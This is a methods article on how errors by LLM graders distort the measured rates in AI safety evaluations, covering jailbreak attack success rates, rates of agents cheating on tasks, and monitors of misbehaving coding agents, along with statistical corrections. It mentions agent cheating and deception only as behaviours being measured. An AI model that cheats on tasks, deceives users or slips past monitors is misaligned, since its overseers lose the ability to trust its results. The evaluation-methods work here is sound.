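# Which Safety Evaluation Results Survive Grader Error

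## What is grader error, and which results does it reach?

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model does something it should not do, such as explaining how to make a weapon, harassing someone or cheating on a task. The evaluator writes prompts or takes them from real conversations, and collects the model's outputs. A grader then labels each output as showing the undesired behaviour or not, and a wrong label is a grader error. The grader may be a person, but because evaluations now usually have so many outputs to label, it is mostly another language model, which many papers call a "judge". The evaluator counts the labels and publishes a table showing the share of outputs that received each one.

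A system card reports a developer's safety tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a typical table of results, which compares four successive models on nine categories of forbidden content. Each cell gives the share of outputs that did not violate OpenAI's policy. OpenAI stated in its earlier card for GPT-5 that language models do the grading. On hate, the score fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, so the apparent violation rate more than doubled, from 5.7% to 13.2%. According to a footnote, the score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such requests do not break the policy, so the model had done nothing wrong in those cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also has a section on tests with challenging prompts of this sort.

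### The two-by-two table

To learn how good a grader is, an evaluator compares its labels with more trusted ones, usually from careful human review. These are the reference labels. Human reviewers make mistakes of their own, but for the moment the reference label can stand for the truth. A positive is an output labelled as showing the undesired behaviour, and each output falls into one of four cells. Here are 1,000 invented outputs, of which 200 really show the behaviour:

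| | Reference label: behaviour present | Reference label: behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the output | 180 (correct flags) | 40 (false positives) | 220 |
| Grader passes the output | 20 (misses) | 760 (correct passes) | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, s, is the share of truly positive outputs that the grader flags, here 180 of 200, or 0.90. Machine-learning papers often call it recall. The false positive rate, f, is the share of truly negative outputs that the grader flags, here 40 of 800, or 0.05. Medical writers prefer to use specificity, which is 1 − f. From here on, "the example grader" refers to this invented grader.

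Youden's index, J, is the difference s − f, in this case 0.85. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 to summarize how well a diagnostic test performs, though C. S. Peirce had published the formula in 1884. A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader with J = 0 flags good and bad outputs at the same rate, so its labels carry no information about which outputs are bad.

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly positive, which is 180 of 220 in the table, or 82%. Unlike s and f, which each come from a single column, precision comes from the top row, which includes both kinds of output. It therefore changes with the proportion of outputs that are truly positive, even when the grader stays the same. If the example grader is given 10,000 outputs of which only 100 are truly positive, it will flag 90 of those and 495 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 15%.

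Published error rates do not always follow these definitions. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 outputs, and the automated grader matched their labels on 234 of them (86.7%). The paper reports a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, and describes the grader as rarely too strict. But both percentages are shares of all 270 outputs, which means 10 false positives and 26 false negatives. Given the stated precision of 94.4%, the grader made about 168 correct flags and 66 correct passes. It therefore flagged 10 of the roughly 76 outputs that were truly negative. By the definitions above, f is about 13%, more than three times the reported figure, and s is about 87%.

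Sometimes a study has labels for only half the table. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits graders on jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get a model past its refusals, often with reworked prompts. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 tries per request, and most tries across the attacks fail, so the researchers had people label only the outputs that a first grader had flagged. Of these 6,642 outputs, 1,437 were harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless), so the first grader's precision on them was 22%. Its s and f can't be calculated from these labels, because both also require the bottom row of the table, which counts the outputs it didn't flag.

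### From the true rate to the reported rate

Write θ for the true rate, the share of outputs that really show the behaviour, and p for the reported rate, the share that the grader flags. A flag can come about in two ways. Either the output shows the behaviour and the grader catches it, which happens for a share sθ of all outputs, or the output is harmless and the grader flags it anyway, which adds f(1 − θ). Hence

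p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

and, after collecting the terms in θ,

p = f + (s − f)θ = f + Jθ.

Because of false positives, even a model that never misbehaves gets a reported rate of f. When the true rate rises by one percentage point, the reported rate rises by only J points. For the example grader, p = 5% + 0.85θ, so a model that never misbehaves gets 5%, a model that always misbehaves gets 90%, and the model in the table, with a true rate of 20%, gets 22%. Someone who knows s and f can solve the equation for the true rate, θ = (p − f) / (s − f), which is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

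This derivation holds whatever the cause of the graders' errors. If s and f are the rates for the outputs being tested, the equation is true by definition, apart from chance variation in the sample. An evaluator who measures s and f on one set of outputs and uses them for another is assuming that they still apply.

Statisticians worked this out for medical screening long before anyone graded language models. A screening test misses some people who have the disease and flags some who don't, so the share of positive tests is not the share of people with the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, cite a 1954 paper by Bross on the problem and take the correction from Rogan and Gladen (1978). Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call the equation for p the "classical misclassification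 relationship" and point to recent uses in estimating how common COVID-19 and various causes of death are.

Papers in this literature differ in what they count as a positive. Lee and colleagues count a correct answer as a positive, so their sensitivity is the specificity of a grader that looks for bad answers, and their specificity is that grader's sensitivity. Their standard example is a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a wrong answer is the undesired behaviour, that grader has s = 0.70 and f = 0.10. J is 0.60 under either convention.

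### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Evaluators often describe a grader by its accuracy, the share of all outputs on which it agrees with the reference label, but graders with the same accuracy can behave quite differently. The example grader is 94% accurate on the 1,000 outputs above and 92.5% accurate on a set where half the outputs are truly positive, so "about 93% accurate" describes it fairly. The three graders below all score 92.5% on the half-and-half set. The last column gives the rate that each would report for a model whose true rate is 2%.

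| Grader | s | f | J | Reported rate at θ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only misses | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.7% |
| Example grader | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 6.7% |
| Makes only false positives | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 16.7% |

The same model looks nearly clean under one grader and worrying under another, and neither accuracy nor J distinguishes the two graders. Telling them apart requires both s and f. A grader can even have high accuracy without detecting anything. A program that passes every output unread is 93% accurate on any test set in which 7% of outputs are truly positive, but its J is zero.

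### Four kinds of result

Published safety results come in four main kinds, and all of them use the grader's labels. The simplest is an overall rate. For example, an evaluator might send Model A 1,000 dangerous requests and report that it gave harmful answers to 12% of them. Comparing these rates across models gives a ranking. If B has a rate of 9%, A has 12% and C has 15%, a customer who wants the safest model picks B.

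A breakdown by category splits the outputs by subject. If Model A fails on 4% of prompts about weapons and 21% of prompts about harassment, its developer might assign the safety team to harassment. The last type of result, a rare-event estimate, measures the rate of behaviour so uncommon that even a large sample contains few cases. If a grader flags 30 of 100,000 conversations as attempts to deceive the user, the developer may report a deception rate of 0.03%.

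Real counterparts are easy to find. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the testing company's results, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on its task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 it listed 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The GPT-5.5 card has both a breakdown by category and rare-event estimates. To make the estimates, OpenAI took de-identified user conversations with GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would be marked as potential violations of the harassment policy. The harassment figure on the card's challenging prompts is 17.8%, about 300 times as high, because OpenAI built that set around cases its models had handled badly.

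### Grader error and sampling error

Every evaluation also has sampling error, because the evaluator sees a limited number of outputs. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different share of flagged outputs. This error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of outputs, and the error bars in a results table usually show it.

Grader error does not shrink in this way. Take a model with a true rate of 10%. The example grader will flag 13.5% of its outputs on average, whether there are 200 of them or 20,000. If the flagged share comes out at exactly that average, the usual 95% interval looks like this:

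| Outputs tested | 95% interval for the reported rate | Contains the true rate of 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8% to 18.2% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 12.0% to 15.0% | No |
| 20,000 | 13.0% to 14.0% | No |

As the test grows, the interval narrows around 13.5% and excludes the right answer more firmly. The small test's interval includes the right answer only because it is so wide. Lee and colleagues observe that existing methods for putting error bars on benchmark scores assume that the grader's labels are correct. An ordinary significance test makes the same assumption, and would not have revealed the translation requests behind GPT-5.5's score on hate, which OpenAI found by examining the cases.

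### Constant and differential error

Grader error is constant when s and f are the same for every model or group in a comparison. All the reported rates then have the same floor and are compressed by the same factor.

Error is differential when s or f differs between the models or groups being compared. This can happen when one model refuses in a roundabout style that the grader scores as compliance. Part of the gap between two reported rates may then come from the grader.

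A grader's error rates can vary a good deal with what it reads. OpenAI's card describes a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents and rates its severity from 0 to 4. On 21 internal transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as level 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or more 97.6% of the time. On 63 borderline cases of level 3, it did so 69% of the time. The same monitor would therefore be less sensitive to an agent whose misbehaviour is mostly borderline than to one that misbehaves flagrantly. The conference poster by Lee and colleagues gives the length of a response as an example of a feature on which a grader's errors can depend. For safety tests, *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists the attack, the model under attack and the subject of the request as such factors.

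Developers have run into this problem in their own comparisons. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations was producing false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models, and said it would investigate further.

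## How far does grader error move an overall rate?

The bias of a reported rate is the average gap between it and the true rate. Subtracting θ from p = sθ + f(1 − θ) gives

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ = f − (1 − s + f)θ.

In the middle expression, false positives add f(1 − θ) to the reported rate and misses take away (1 − s)θ, so only the difference between them reaches the results table. The two are equal at the cancelling rate,

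θ* = f / (f + 1 − s).

The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below the cancelling rate, θ*, and too low when the true rate is above it. For the example grader, θ* is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third.

| True rate | False positives add | Misses remove | Reported rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 0.2 | 6.7% | +4.7 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.0 | 13.5% | +3.5 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 30.5% | +0.5 |
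| 50% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 47.5% | −2.5 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 8.0 | 73.0% | −7.0 |

A grader can make false positives only on harmless outputs and misses only on harmful ones. At a true rate of 2%, 98 of every 100 outputs could become false positives and only two could be missed, so the reported rate rises to 6.7%, more than three times the true one. At a true rate of 80%, most outputs are harmful and misses dominate, so the reported rate falls to 73%. This error is larger in percentage points but usually matters less, because the reader still learns that the model fails most of the time. A reader who sees 6.7% instead of 2% may reject a model that meets a 5% limit.

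### Why mid-range rates often survive

Since f + 1 − s equals 1 − J, the bias has a shorter form:

p − θ = (1 − J)(θ* − θ).

The error in the measured rate equals 1 − J times the distance between the true rate and the cancelling rate. For the example grader, 1 − J is 0.15, so the measured rate is within two percentage points of the true rate when the true rate is between 20% and 46%.

The cancelling rate θ* depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. It is 50% when the false positive rate equals the miss rate, and it moves towards 0% as misses become relatively more common and towards 100% as false positives do. Lee and colleagues' example grader, with s = 0.70 and f = 0.10, has a cancelling rate of 25%. Mid-range rates survive only if the grader makes both kinds of mistake at comparable rates. Of the two graders in the previous section, the one that makes only misses would turn a true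 50% into 42.5%, and the one that makes only false positives would turn it into 57.5%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) slightly overstates the case in saying that the uncorrected rate is unbiased only when the grader is perfect. With an imperfect grader, the uncorrected rate is also unbiased when the model's true rate is θ*, but an evaluator can't rely on this without already knowing the true rate.

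Two published graders show how the ratio and the size of the errors separately affect an overall rate. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six graders on 330 human-labeled outputs, 73 of which were successful jailbreaks. The most accurate grader, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 95.2% of the outputs. The JailbreakBench benchmark's grading prompt, which calls for a single overall verdict, matched them on 85.5% using the same language model.

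Mu's percentages imply 10 false positives and 6 misses for JADES, against 30 and 18 for JailbreakBench. Because JailbreakBench made three times as many mistakes of each kind, both graders' false positives and misses would cancel at the same true rate, about 32%. At any other true rate, JailbreakBench's errors move the measured rate three times as far. On these outputs, where the true rate was 22.1%, JADES gave 23.3% and JailbreakBench 25.8%. If the same error rates held for a model with a true rate of 2%, JADES would give 5.6% and JailbreakBench 12.9%.

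Cancellation can also hide a grader's mistakes. At a true rate of 30%, the example grader mislabels 65 of every 1,000 outputs (35 false positives and 30 misses), yet the overall rate is off by only half a point. A close match between a grader's total and a human total therefore doesn't show that the grader is sound, since the true rate in that test may have been near θ*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, noting that a grader can match the human rate and still disagree with people about individual outputs.

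### How large a test has to be before the bias shows

As the previous section showed, a larger test narrows the confidence interval without correcting the bias from grader error. How large a test can get before that bias matters depends on the rate being measured.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that common jailbreak datasets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. It works through a case with 75 successes in 150 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. If the example grader had produced that 50% rate, the true rate would be about 52.9%, well inside the interval. The bias would exceed half the interval's width only if the test had more than about 1,100 prompts. For a model with a true rate of 2%, which the example grader would measure as 6.7% on average, the bias would exceed half the interval's width at about 110 prompts.

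In a jailbreak test of the usual size, sampling error is a bigger problem than grader error for a mid-range rate, but grader error is the bigger problem for a low one. To remove the bias from grader error, an evaluator has to estimate s and f from human labels. Those estimates are also uncertain, and a larger test set doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

### When one flag among many outputs is enough

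Many safety tests give the model several chances to fail. The evaluator collects N outputs for each prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if the grader flags any of them. Jailbreak papers call the resulting share of prompts an attack success rate. The rule makes sense, since an attacker needs only one harmful answer, but it also gives the grader N chances to make a false positive. If the model never fails and the grader's mistakes are independent of one another, the grader passes all N outputs with probability (1 − f)^N. The prompt therefore counts as a failure with probability

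1 − (1 − f)^N.

The table shows what this does to a model that never fails.

| False positive rate per output | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 50 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

A grader that wrongly flags one harmless output in a hundred would pass most accuracy checks. With 100 outputs per prompt, it makes a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of prompts. To keep that figure under 5%, the evaluator needs a false positive rate below about 1 in 2,000. Confirming that rate would take roughly 6,000 human-checked harmless outputs with no false positives.

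Misses no longer offset false positives, because a prompt with several harmful outputs still counts as a failure if the grader catches one of them or wrongly flags a harmless output. A model that fails independently on 0.1% of its outputs will fail at least once on 9.5% of prompts when each prompt is sampled 100 times. A grader with s = 0.90 and f = 0.01 would report 66.5%, three points more than it would report for a model that never fails.

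The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but real mistakes tend to cluster. A grader that misreads one style of refusal will misread it again when the same prompt produces that style again. Suppose a grader flags a tenth of the harmless outputs on one prompt in ten and none elsewhere. Its average false positive rate is still 1%, but with 100 outputs per prompt it spoils only 10% of prompts, compared with 63% if mistakes were independent. The formula overstates the damage when mistakes cluster this way, and the average f per output is not enough to tell by how much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including the rule that combines many labels into one verdict.

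They also ran an experiment that shows how large the effect can be. They put 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one answer per request, none of their three graders found a single failure. They then collected 100 answers per request:

| Grader | Requests counted as failures |
|---|---|
| Keyword check for stock refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
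| Qwen3-30B with a detailed scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | about 42% |

The keyword check counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and some of the answers it accepted were incoherent. On single answers, it had looked as good as the other two graders. If the informal reading is roughly right, much of the increase is real, because asking again brings out harmful answers that a single try misses, but the keyword check made the increase look more than twice as large as it was. The 42% is a rough estimate because it comes from one person's subjective judgement.

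Beyer and colleagues warned in 2025 that attacks with many tries look stronger than attacks with only one, because each try gives the grader another chance to flag a harmless output by mistake. They ask researchers to allow for the false positive rate when judging such results, and to read the flagged outputs wherever possible. Reading only the flagged outputs is often practical, and a careful reader who finds no harmful output among a prompt's flags can remove that prompt from the count.

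Conversation-level measures have the same structure. If an evaluator counts a conversation as bad when the grader flags any turn, N is the number of turns, which users control. With a false positive rate of 1% per turn and independent mistakes, the grader marks 4.9% of harmless five-turn conversations as bad, and 33.1% of harmless forty-turn ones. A model that people talk to for longer will look worse even if it never misbehaves. OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.5 in ordinary use avoid this problem by counting single turns.

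### The "Coin Flip for Safety" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, the 2026 audit that illustrated precision in the previous section, examined how well graders judge the outputs of real attacks. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and put them to four open models of different sizes. They used five test methods, ranging from plain requests to attacks with thousands of tries. A fine-tuned model called StrongREJECT graded the outputs first, and people then labelled the ones it flagged.

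The paper gives the number of human labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The larger figure must be right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and got 4,272 more labels from a labelling company. The company's labellers had to pass a ten-example quiz. When the researchers reviewed 90 assignments, they found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful.

Labellers used a scale from 1 (open refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and anything rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. This included partial compliance and instructions that would not have worked. Even with this broad definition, StrongREJECT's precision was only 22%.

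The researchers then tested four more graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For this part they used 2,746 outputs, chosen so that each pairing of model and attack had as many harmful outputs as harmless ones, which means guessing would score 50%. The paper gives the graders' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. HarmBench's classifier scored as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and reached 58% on Gemma-27B's.

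Changing the threshold at which a grader flags an output did not make the results reliable. One standard measure that does not depend on the threshold is the chance that a grader scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Averaging the scores of several graders did not help much either, and on some requests nearly all the graders gave the same wrong answer.

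#### What happens when precision scales the rates

To estimate how much of each attack's success was real, the researchers multiplied its success rate by the grader's precision. On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model, this adjustment sharply lowered the rates of several attacks. In the paper's leading example, the attack that relies most on repeated tries went from the highest success rate to the lowest, which raises separate problems.

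For single outputs, multiplying the reported rate by the precision gives sθ, the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged. For the example grader at a true rate of 20%, that is 22% × 82%, or 18%. This scaling removes the false positives but does not add back the misses, so the result cannot exceed the true rate.

When a success rate for requests is based on many tries at each one, multiplying it by the precision for single outputs can give too low a figure, because a request with ten flagged outputs is more likely to have produced a real failure than a request with one. If each flag had an independent 22% chance of being correct, the chance of a real failure would be 22% with one flag, 71% with five and 92% with ten.

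The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. This makes a verdict more reliable on average, but if the model never does anything harmful on a request, even ten flags would all be false positives. Only someone who reads the outputs can identify those requests.

#### What the selection of outputs does to the accuracy figures

The audit's main limitation is that it labelled only outputs StrongREJECT had flagged. The labels show how the other graders perform on a hard subset, but not how accurate any grader is on ordinary outputs, most of which are refusals that are easy to recognize.

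Suppose one of the four graders were an exact copy of StrongREJECT. It would flag all 2,746 outputs again, getting the harmful half right and the harmless half wrong, so it would score 50% even if it were 95% accurate on ordinary outputs. A grader with the example grader's error rates, but whose mistakes were unrelated to StrongREJECT's, would score 92.5%. If graders tend to misjudge the same outputs, we would expect scores near 50%. The audit also has direct evidence that they do. On outputs that all the other graders got wrong, three of the four graders were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

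HarmBench's classifier does much better on outputs that no grader has selected. Mu tested it on 400 outputs, including refusals, from five attacks, and it agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of them. The two studies also used different models, attacks and labelling rules, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Still, the audit's claim that graders do only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial evaluations is too broad as a statement about accuracy.

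The audit is much more relevant to attacks with many tries. Under the any-output rule, one flagged output makes the attack count as a success, even if the grader correctly passed thousands of refusals. The success rate then depends on the kind of output the audit examined, and StrongREJECT was wrong on more than three quarters of those.

### When the errors run mostly one way

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, propose a defence for models that take spoken input. They measure its effect with a language-model grader, which they checked against human labels on 500 outputs. They sampled these by model and test condition, so the check covers both rows of the two-by-two table. The annotators did not know which model had produced an output, whether the defence was on, or how the grader had labelled it.

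| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags the output | 183 | 43 | 226 |
| Grader passes the output | 3 | 271 | 274 |
| Total | 186 | 314 | 500 |

The grader agreed with the annotators on 90.8% of outputs. It flagged 183 of 186 unsafe outputs (s = 98.4%) and 43 of 314 safe ones (f = 13.7%). In all 43 false positives, the model clearly refused, then added something harmless on the same topic, such as an explanation of the danger or advice on prevention.

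Lin and colleagues infer from the 43 false positives and 3 misses that the grader's bias is strictly one-sided. They conclude that their reported success rates are upper bounds on the true rates and that they have, if anything, underestimated the benefit of their defence.

The first conclusion holds for most of the paper's results. With these error rates θ* is 89.5%, and almost all of the paper's rates are far below that. One model with a rival defence is above it, with a reported rate of 90.8%. The formula gives a true rate of 91.0%, so the reported rate is not an upper bound, although the difference is trivial. A grader that makes more false positives than misses in one sample can still understate the rate when the true rate is high enough.

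A larger difficulty is that the false positive rate cannot be 13.7% everywhere. If it were, even a model that never failed would have a reported failure rate of about 13.7%, but seven of the eight rates with the defence on in the paper's main results are lower than that. On one set of 520 spoken requests, the grader flagged only three of one defended model's answers (0.6%). A false positive rate of 13.7% would have produced about 71 flags. Another model had no flags on that set even without the defence. The grader's false positive rate must be far lower on those outputs than on the 500 that people checked.

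This weakens the upper bounds only slightly. If the grader still misses only 1.6% of unsafe outputs and the true rate is 10%, a false positive rate of 0.2% is enough to outweigh the misses. Even with no false positives, the reported rate would fall short of the true rate by only 1.6% of its value.

The conclusion that the defence's benefit is underestimated is less secure, because it assumes that s and f are the same with and without the defence. On one model and one set of requests, the reported rate fell from 51.6% without the defence to 10.8% with it, a drop of 40.8 points. If s and f were the same in both conditions, the true drop would be about 48 points, and the benefit would be underestimated. But the defence changes how the model refuses, and the false positives all came from a particular way of refusing. If the false positive rate was 13.7% without the defence and zero with it, the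 true rates would be 44.8% and 11.0%, a drop of about 34 points, and the reported benefit would be too large. Separate counts of the 43 false positives with and without the defence would help show whether the benefit is underestimated or overestimated.

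## How is a rate corrected, and when does correction make it worse?

The Rogan–Gladen correction solves p = f + Jθ for the true rate. Subtracting f takes away the floor of false positives, and dividing by J undoes the compression:

θ = (p − f) / J = (p − f) / (s − f).

When the example grader (s = 0.90, f = 0.05) reports 6.7%, the corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%.

An evaluator has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, which consists of outputs with both a grader label and a reference label. A few hundred outputs give only rough estimates. Errors in the estimates cause errors in the corrected rate, and these can be larger than the bias that the correction removes.

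### How uncertain a corrected rate is

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its sampling error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For a corrected rate, statisticians use the delta method, which works out how far the result moves when each input moves slightly. A small rise in p raises the corrected rate by 1/J times as much. A small rise in f lowers it by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and a small rise in s lowers it by θ/J times as much. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its input and adding the results gives

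Var ≈ [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J².

Here n is the number of outputs in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly harmless and truly harmful outputs in the calibration set. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper.

The division by J² applies to all three terms. It multiplies the variance by 1.38 for the example grader and by 25 for a grader with J = 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports an estimated J of only 0.09 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.25) for Mistral Large when it graded biology answers by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The interval includes zero, so those labels may carry no information, and dividing by 0.09 would multiply any error in p by about 11.

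The factors (1 − θ)² and θ² determine which error rate matters. Suppose the example grader flags 6.7% of 2,000 outputs, and the evaluator has estimated s from 200 harmful outputs and f from 200 harmless ones.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard error of the input | Effect on the corrected rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate, from 2,000 outputs | 0.6 points | ±1.3 points |
| False positive rate, from 200 harmless outputs | 1.5 points | ±3.5 points |
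| Sensitivity, from 200 harmful outputs | 2.1 points | ±0.1 points |
| All three together | | ±3.7 points |

The corrected rate is therefore 2%, ±3.7 points. This range excludes the reported 6.7%, but it is too wide to distinguish a model that fails on one output in twenty from one that never fails. More test outputs would reduce only the error in the first row. To reduce the contribution from f to ±1 point, the evaluator would need about 2,400 harmless outputs with reference labels.

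### Estimates below zero

The calibration set in this example should contain about 10 false positives among its 200 harmless outputs. The corrected rate is 4.3% if it contains 6 and −0.4% if it contains 14. About 13% of calibration sets of this size would contain 14 or more by chance.

The formula gives a negative rate whenever the estimate of f exceeds the reported rate, and a rate above 100% whenever the reported rate exceeds the estimate of s. Flor, Weiß and colleagues simulated about a million disease surveys in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (2020) and got an impossible result in 4% of them. They spread the true rates evenly between 0% and 100%, but safety evaluators more often work with rates near zero, where impossible results are more common.

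Evaluators usually report a negative estimate as 0%. The 0% means only that the grader flagged no more outputs than false positives alone would explain, so the model may still misbehave.

A negative estimate can also indicate that s and f come from the wrong kind of data. In the previous section's spoken-input example, correcting the reported 0.6% with the false positive rate from the human check would give about −15%, which is too far below zero to be due to chance. Flor and colleagues advise against correcting in such cases until someone has checked whether the error rates apply.

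In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, one or two test results greatly change the corrected rate. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. The false positive rate came from a separate study with only 32 HIV-negative women, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been −1.0%.

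Four of the standard confidence intervals that Flor and colleagues tested contained the true rate much less often than the nominal 95% of the time. Three of them treat s and f as known, and the fourth relies on a normal approximation that fails in small samples. The interval that Lang and Reiczigel proposed in 2014 came close to 95%. It adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to the counts used to estimate s, and does the same for f. It also makes a similar adjustment to the test sample, shifts the centre slightly and applies the variance formula above. The imaginary labels matter most when a small calibration set contains no grader errors, because the unadjusted formula would then treat the grader as perfect.

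The Lang–Reiczigel interval, which Lee and colleagues recommend for language-model graders, runs from 0% to 5.3% for the example above. A Bayesian estimate did about as well in Flor and colleagues' simulations, and it always lies between 0% and 100%.

### When the uncorrected rate is closer to the truth

Correcting a rate reduces its bias but increases its variance. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, equals the squared bias plus the variance. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Greiner showed in 2003 that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

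The table gives the root mean squared error for the example grader, with a test of 2,000 outputs and the same calibration set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs.

| True rate | Typical error, uncorrected | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 3.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 30% | 1.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 50% | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |

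Correction greatly improves the estimate when the true rate is 2% but makes it worse at 30%, which is close to the rate at which this grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out. The uncorrected rate is the better estimate when the true rate is between about 23% and 44%. A larger calibration set would narrow that range.

Even so, an evaluator has to estimate s and f to tell whether the true rate is probably in that range. It is sensible to report both the raw and corrected rates, with the Lang–Reiczigel interval around the corrected rate.

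### Why not just use the human labels?

Correcting a grader's labels can give a less precise rate than ignoring the grader. An evaluator who can pay for 400 human labels could skip the grader and report the share of harmful outputs among 400 chosen at random. At a true rate of 2%, that share has a 95% margin of ±1.4 points. If the evaluator uses the 400 labels to estimate s and f and correct the example grader's labels, the margin is about ±2.5 points, even with an unlimited number of graded outputs.

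Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a grader beats using the human labels alone. The example grader meets their condition for true rates between about 8% and 87%. A grader whose two error rates are equal doesn't meet it at any true rate unless J is above 0.71. Lee and colleagues also tested seven language models as graders of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better, and none was accurate enough to meet the condition. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

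### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the grader while keeping the advantage of the human labels. It starts with a random sample of the outputs being scored. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 outputs, picks 400 at random for people to label, and runs the grader on all 10,000. In the sample, people label 22.5% of outputs harmful and the grader flags 25%, so the grader's rate is 2.5 percentage points too high. The grader flags 22% of the other 9,600 outputs, and subtracting 2.5 points gives a PPI estimate of 19.5%.

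The same calculation can start from the human figure. The grader flagged 25% of the sample but only 22% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more harmful outputs than usual. PPI lowers the human figure by the whole difference of 3 points, from 22.5% to 19.5%. But if the grader is poor, its flags are weak evidence of whether the sample was unusual, and a smaller adjustment would be better.

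A later version, PPI++, chooses the size of the adjustment:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in the rest − grader's rate in the sample).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the human rate alone. Chen and colleagues give the value of λ that minimizes the variance. With m human-labelled outputs and n others, it is

λ = [n / (n + m)] × Jθ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)].

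The evaluator fills in estimates for the unknown quantities. For the example grader at a true rate of 20%, λ is 0.76, and the estimate becomes 22.5% − 0.76 × 3%, or 20.2%.

Because J is in the numerator of λ, λ shrinks towards zero as a grader gets worse, and PPI++ approaches the human rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so its result becomes very unstable when the grader is bad. The next table applies the variance formulas for all four methods to 400 randomly chosen human labels and 9,600 other outputs. The weak grader has s = 0.60 and f = 0.40, so its J is 0.2.

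| Standard error, in points | Human labels alone | PPI++ | PPI | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example grader, true rate 20% | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Example grader, true rate 2% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
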